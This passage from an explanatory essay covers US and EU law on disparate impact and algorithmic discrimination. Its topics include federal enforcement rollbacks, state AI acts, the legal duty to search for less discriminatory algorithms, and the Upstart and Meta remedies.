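While private plaintiffs struggled to get data, the agencies best placed to help them withdrew. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* describes as telling federal agencies to reduce or end their pursuit of disparate-impact liability. The order's main argument is that this liability treats unequal outcomes as a sign of discrimination even where nobody intended any. In the administration's view, businesses then have to consider race and balance their numbers to avoid being sued, which is itself a form of discrimination.

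The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported Mobley in court, citing its own guidance on AI in hiring. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Even before the order, the agency had not brought a lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

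In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, its rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It also narrowed the rule's ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and barred some lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. The bureau argues that Congress never authorised disparate-impact liability under the act because the act, unlike Title VII, has no wording about the effects of a practice. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

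The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB on October 29, 2026, in the second lawsuit over its changes to fair lending rules, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Rouzer (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. They argue that lending discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms in AI-based products, and cite a finding that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income or loan size. This finding does not establish the reason for the denials, but disparate-impact law exists to make lenders explain such gaps.

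The critics also point out that the old rule prohibited only practices with no legitimate business justification. This is a good reply to the claim that the law punishes unequal outcomes as such, because an employer or lender with a sound reason for a practice could keep it even if it produced a gap. It does less to address the worry about how employers behave when they fear a lawsuit, since that fear led New Haven to throw out its firefighters' exam.

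### What survives

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* notes that the order does not affect cases like Mobley's and might encourage state agencies to bring more of their own. However, private lawsuits cannot fully replace EEOC enforcement, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, before anyone has sued, whereas Mobley had to survive a motion to dismiss with no evidence except his own rejections.

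Borrowers are in a weaker position than job applicants. Someone refused a mortgage can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 to cover disparate impact. Someone refused a car loan would have to persuade a court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers disparate impact, despite the new regulation.

Several states have strengthened their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned uses of AI in employment decisions that have a discriminatory effect, and Colorado has its own law on automated decisions. In May 2026, Connecticut's governor signed an act that bars employers from citing their use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that this provision took effect on October 1, 2026, a year before the act's main duties to notify applicants. The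 provision covers any tool whose score, ranking or recommendation is a "substantial factor" in the decision.

This provision, which Mills calls the strictest on employer liability of any state, may change less than that suggests. Blaming the software was never a recognised defence to disparate impact, and Lin had already rejected the idea that companies could escape liability by handing hiring over to AI. The act does settle the point in Connecticut without years of litigation.

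The act's allowance for bias testing could also encourage employers to disclose tests that federal privilege lets them keep secret, because they will presumably have to show the tests to the state's human rights commission to get credit for them.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

European law puts more of the burden on the defendant than US law does. Under the EU's racial equality directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The claimant has to establish facts that make discrimination plausible, and the defendant must then disprove it. Because the practice has to be necessary, the defendant generally also has to show that no less harmful alternative would have worked, whereas in the US the plaintiff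 has to identify such an alternative.

A system's opacity can count against the defendant. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, workers could not tell how their employer calculated pay. The European Court of Justice held that if women earn less on average under such a pay system, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, used similar reasoning about Deliveroo's software, which gave riders lower priority for shifts if they missed a booked one for any reason, including a strike. The company did not explain in detail how the ranking worked, and the court ruled against it.

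Claimants still need initial evidence, which can be hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the European Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can help establish a presumption of discrimination. Statistics on ethnicity are often missing because many European countries restrict their collection. In *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis (2025) adds that people often cannot find out whether a public body uses an algorithm at all. When French campaigners requested details of the system that scores family-benefit recipients for risk, the agency released the code of earlier models but not the current one, and blacked out parts of the list of variables. Opponents have since challenged the system in France's highest administrative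 court, arguing that it discriminates by sex, family status, age and disability.

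## Can the law require a developer to train a fairer model?

US disparate-impact law already gives companies an indirect reason to train fairer models. An employer or lender can lose at the third step of a case if another model, known to researchers as a less discriminatory algorithm, would serve its purpose with a smaller disparity, so it has reason to look for one first. Some legal scholars want to make searching for less discriminatory algorithms a legal duty, and Colorado and the EU have written obligations about bias into AI law. These approaches are more realistic if developers can reduce disparities without losing much accuracy.

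### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, start from "model multiplicity", the finding that a prediction problem usually has many solutions that are about equally accurate. If one model makes errors, another can often make the same number of errors about different people. Here are two possible models for the 200 applicants:

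| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, wrongly selected | 12 | 5 |
| Group A, wrongly rejected | 8 | 15 |
| Group A, total selected | 64 | 50 |
| Group B, wrongly selected | 8 | 15 |
| Group B, wrongly rejected | 12 | 5 |
| Group B, total selected | 26 | 40 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Both models select 90 people and disagree with 40 of the recruiters' marks, 20 in each group, so both are 80% accurate. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer Model 2. Model 2 still leaves some people worse off, since it wrongly rejects seven more applicants from group A than Model 1 does.

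Developers already produce many candidate models as they try different inputs and settings. Black and colleagues argue that comparing the candidates' disparities as well as their accuracy adds little work. Changing what a model predicts can also reduce disparities. In research they cite on US tax audits, a model that predicted how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether someone had cheated, had smaller disparities and needed no new data.

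They argue that a model with a disparity can't be a business "necessity" if the company could have found an equally good model with a smaller disparity through reasonable effort. Some early courts took a similar view. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative. Four years later the Supreme Court said it was up to the plaintiff to prove there was one, and Congress adopted that framework in 1991.

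Black and colleagues would keep the plaintiff's step but also require the company to show that it had searched for alternatives. The company would need to collect or estimate people's protected attributes, measure disparities before and after deployment, look for alternatives, and record why it stopped looking. This gives the work to the company, which has the data and modelling tools that the plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to obtain. The idea is still a proposal. They hoped the EEOC and the CFPB would adopt it through guidance, but both agencies have since retreated from disparate impact.

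### How far a search can go

A company might object that its accuracy makes a disparity unavoidable. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when that is true. They measure a model's usefulness as TPR − λ × FPR, where λ sets how much wrong selections count. A rule with no gap in selection rates can be at least as useful as the current model if, and only if, the current model's usefulness is no higher than

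$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](\text{BR}_1 - \text{BR}_2)$$

Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two groups, *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of people with and without the outcome, and BR<sub>1</sub> and BR<sub>2</sub> are the base rates, where BR<sub>1</sub> is higher. For the 200 applicants, setting λ to 110/90 makes a wrong selection count as much as a wrong rejection. The threshold is then 1 − (100/90) × 0.3, or two thirds, which corresponds to an accuracy of 85%. An employer whose model is 80% accurate therefore can't blame the gap on the base rates alone.

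That doesn't mean the employer can build the alternative. Under the theorem, the alternative can be any set of decisions about the 200 people, including one that no model could reach from the available inputs. In the earlier example where the only input was a degree, the model was 79% accurate, well below the threshold, yet every other rule based on degrees was less accurate. Laufer and colleagues say that their result rebuts an excuse but does not guarantee that a better model is available.

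A company might also say that searching for a less discriminatory rule is too hard. If applicants fall into 40 types and a rule accepts or rejects each type, there are more than a trillion possible rules. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any of them is less discriminatory without being less useful is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But they also give an efficient method for getting as close as one likes to the least discriminatory rule, assuming full information about the population. The objection therefore fails if the law requires only a meaningful improvement.

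Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) offer a more exact method for linear models, which calculate a score as a weighted sum of the inputs. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the method limits both false positive and false negative rates and uses mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation that can prove no better solution exists, though only for the dataset used.

Cruder searches can also find fairer models. On the US census income data, Laufer and colleagues retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the training records and kept the version with the smallest disparity on separate data. On average, training more versions led to a smaller disparity on new people without making the model less useful.

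A search like this needs a final test of the chosen model on fresh data, because its low measured gap is partly due to chance. If 100 models all had a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement had a standard error of 2 points, the lowest measured gap would be about 5 points, and a company that reported it would be claiming an improvement that didn't exist.

A court may have no fresh data on which to test a proposed alternative. A plaintiff who had seen both the training records and the later applicants could propose a rule that selects everyone marked "hire" in the first set and an equal share of each group in the second. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap between groups on the second, but would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no purely numerical definition of a fairer alternative is adequate. A court has to judge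 whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on new people, and it should be wary of one that is much more complex than the original.

Hindsight causes a similar problem. Two models may look identical during development, and only data from actual applicants shows that the one the company rejected would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think pre-deployment data is the fairer basis for judging what the company did, while a court deciding which model the company should use from now on would want all the data.

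*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The alternative must be at least as accurate for each group, so it cannot reduce disparities by making predictions less accurate for any group. The test starts by assuming that no such alternative exists, which gives a company with little data an advantage because a small sample may not be enough to reject that assumption.

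### Upstart: when is an alternative good enough?

Upstart, a US company, uses machine learning and unconventional data about applicants to assess loans. A 2020 CFPB letter set out a plan that required Upstart to test its model for disparities and research less discriminatory versions. That December, Upstart signed an agreement with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The agreement appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). If the monitor found an adverse impact, it was to look for alternatives that kept the model's predictive power.

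The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that any input was a close proxy for a protected attribute, and no disparity in prices. But the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. This disparity led to a search for alternative models, though Relman Colfax stressed that it did not by itself show a violation, because the comparison did not control for creditworthiness.

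The monitor, Relman Colfax, tried different combinations of inputs and different training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities and similar performance. This took most of two years, even with Upstart's cooperation. By the time the third report came out in September 2022, Upstart had updated its model, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use the search method on current and future versions instead of adopting a particular alternative.

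Upstart accepted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations but rejected this approach, saying it would unacceptably reduce accuracy. It offered an alternative that it said could substantially reduce the disparities in approvals. According to a joint statement that Upstart published, the monitor did not validate that claim. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the parties still at an impasse.

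Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to tell whether two models perform comparably. The monitor reasoned that an alternative model was good enough if its result fell within the margin of uncertainty for Upstart's own model, since Upstart had accepted that its model might perform that badly.

A made-up example shows the appeal and the weakness of this rule. Suppose a lender tests its model on 10,000 past loans and finds 1,000 errors, an error rate of 10% with a 95% margin from about 9.4% to 10.6%. An alternative makes 1,050 errors, or 10.5%, so it passes. But both models were tested on the same loans, so the lender can compare them loan by loan. Suppose only the lender's model is right on 150 loans, and only the alternative is right on 100. That difference of 50 loans is more than three standard errors, so the alternative really is slightly worse, even though it falls inside the margin.

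The monitor's rule also gives a wider margin to a lender with less data, so that lender would have to accept worse alternatives. But a slightly worse model may still be a valid alternative in law. Black and colleagues point out that some authorities require alternatives to be "equally effective" and others only comparable. It could be reasonable to give up half a percentage point of accuracy for a large reduction in a disparity, but the two sides had no agreed rule for deciding this and no judge to impose one.

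### Meta: a correction with targets

In the Meta case, the government obtained measurable targets. In June 2022, it accused the company of using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act to decide who saw housing ads, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. Even if an advertiser was willing to show an ad to everyone in a city, Meta's system chose which of those people saw it. Under a settlement approved that month, Meta dropped a tool for finding audiences and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

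The system compares the people who have seen a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity, then adjusts delivery to narrow the differences. This is closer to post-processing than to a training-time intervention, because it corrects the results of Meta's predictions about users without requiring fairer predictions. Meta also said it would extend the approach to job and credit ads, RTTNews reported.

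In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for how closely the audience that saw a housing ad had to match the audience eligible to see it. By the end of that year, the difference had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered ads by sex and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. If half the eligible audience were women, for example, an ad within the limit would have an audience that was 40% to 60% female. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed compliance, according to Marketing Dive, and the court could settle disputes.

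*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads and found that it reduced the differences between audiences. The system also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

The settlement's terms also left room for results that met the targets without helping anyone:

- They count impressions, meaning each time an ad appears, instead of people. If 500 men see an ad once and 100 women see it five times each, the impressions are equal, although five times as many men have seen the ad.
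- They permit levelling down. If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women from equal eligible groups, Meta could close the gap by showing it to 200 fewer men.
- They let Meta apply the system only to small advertisers.

The researchers' own method lowered advertisers' costs and showed the ads to more people in every group, so the drawbacks came from how Meta and the government designed the remedy rather than from reducing disparities itself. A target gives a company a reason to improve the measured number, and here that number only partly reflected who saw housing ads.

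Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. By then the federal government had turned against disparate-impact enforcement, so it had little reason to seek an extension. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system is still running or how large the differences between audiences now are. A settlement can compel a company to change its system for a few years, but after that the change will last only if a law requires it or the company chooses to keep it.

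### Colorado's two acts

Colorado tried to create a lasting duty with a 2024 act that required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional disparate impact. The act covered decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers had to disclose how they had trained a system and what risks of discrimination it posed, and deployers had to assess its impact and manage the risks. The act did not prescribe any training method, but a developer that found a large disparity would have had a strong reason to retrain the system.

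The act never took effect. Lawmakers postponed it to June 30, 2026, and on April 9 of that year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, and that the state was forcing the company to change its training data and instructions to fit official views on fairness and race. This claim is easier to make about a chatbot that answers political questions than about a score that ranks loan applicants. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, and the state agreed to hold off on enforcing the act.

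Colorado then replaced the act. The governor signed the new version on May 14, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and gives individuals procedural rights instead:

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Notice | The deployer tells people that it uses automated technology in the decision |
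| Explanation | Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer describes the technology's role in plain language |
| Correction | People can correct inaccurate personal data, but not predictions or scores |
| Human review | A trained person with authority to change the decision reconsiders it, where "commercially reasonable" |

Developers must also tell deployers which categories of data they used for training and what limitations they know of. None of this requires anyone to measure or reduce a disparity. If a hiring model reproduces the recruiters' marks, an applicant from group B may receive a clear explanation and find that every fact in her file is correct. Human review could help her if the reviewer reassesses her qualifications, but it would not change how the model treats the next applicant.

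The act does strengthen existing anti-discrimination law in some ways. A developer and a deployer share liability according to their fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. Using automated technology is not a defence. These rules could make vendors such as Workday easier to sue in Colorado and give them some reason to train fairer models.

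Enforcement of the new duties looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber wants at least a year's delay because a promise of leniency isn't binding.

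Even that enforcement may be delayed, because the April court order in *xAI v. Weiser* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. The case was still open in mid-November.

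### Does reducing a disparity mean using race?

The Justice Department argued that Colorado's 2024 AI act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways, by compelling discrimination and by authorising it (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

The second claim concerned an exemption for systems used only to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department said let companies discriminate on purpose. A legislature can remove such an exemption and keep the duty to prevent disparities. The replacement act does not contain the exemption.

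The claim that the act compelled discrimination is more far-reaching. It runs as follows:

1. A company is liable for disparities it didn't intend, so it has to monitor its system's results by race and sex.
2. Real systems nearly always show some disparity.
3. The safest response is to adjust the system until the disparity disappears, so in the department's words "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".
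4. The state is therefore pushing companies to treat people differently because of race and sex, which it could not do itself.

The third step of the department's argument is the weakest. The act required reasonable care, and a company that had looked for a fairer model and found none could have argued that it had met that standard. But a cautious company might still equalize its numbers to avoid a lawsuit, and the argument depends on that pressure.

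Black and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, based on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions. They reply that the equal protection clause does not bind private companies, but this doesn't answer the Justice Department, whose complaint is about what the state makes companies do. Their other reply, which does answer it, is that the Court objected to using a person's race to decide that person's case. A developer who compares two finished models and picks the one with the smaller racial gap makes no decision about any particular applicant. If neither model takes race as an input, two people with the same qualifications get the same score whatever their race.

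*Ricci v. DeStefano* gives this reply some support. The court ruled that New Haven could not discard its exam results, but it said that an employer may consider how to design a test so that everyone has a fair chance before giving it. Choosing a model before using it on real applicants looks more like designing an exam than discarding its results.

However, the developer still chooses Model 2 over Model 1 because of its effect on racial groups, and 14 fewer people from group A are selected as a result. A judge who thinks the purpose of the choice is decisive could find it unlawful. The distinction between choosing a model and training one for parity can also be hard to draw. A developer who retrains a model 100 times and keeps the version with the smallest gap has much the same aim as one who adds a fairness penalty and tries 100 values of λ. Black and colleagues accept that training a model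 to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns, and they defend only the choice among models.

A developer faces the least legal risk when it fixes a flaw that would need fixing even if it caused no disparity. Replacing cost with illness as the label in the health-care algorithm reduced a racial disparity, but the change would have been justified even if nobody had measured race, because the programme was meant for sick patients. No court has yet ruled on the Justice Department's argument, and Colorado's replacement act removed the duty that the argument challenged.

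### The EU's rules on data and sensitive attributes

The EU's AI Act regulates training more directly. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Their developers must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce any they find. These measures could include reweighing the data or collecting more records. The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum disparity.

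Checking for bias usually requires data on protected attributes, but EU data protection law generally prohibits processing sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10 of the AI Act made a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a replaces that exception and extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. An organisation may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

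Article 4a removes a legal obstacle, but it doesn't require anyone to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. It also doesn't fill gaps in ethnicity data, and people who remember how the Dutch Tax Administration used nationality may not want to provide that data.

The EU has postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems such as hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether Article 10 makes models fairer.

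Critics object that the act regulates bias but not discrimination. It is modelled on product-safety law, which requires a manufacturer to follow a proper process before selling a product. Liability under discrimination law depends on whether a practice put a group at a disadvantage and whether the organisation can justify it. A developer can examine its data carefully and sell a model that meets every requirement, but an employer can then use it with a strict cut-off that rejects far more people from one group. For most of these systems, the developer also assesses its own compliance, and someone the model wrongly rejects gets no compensation under the act.

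The criticism is right about what the act leaves out, but Europe's discrimination laws still apply alongside it. The two could reinforce each other, because the act requires developers to document their data and their checks for bias, and lets national equality bodies request those documents. Whether claimants benefit will depend on equality bodies having the staff to request the documents and the expertise to understand them.
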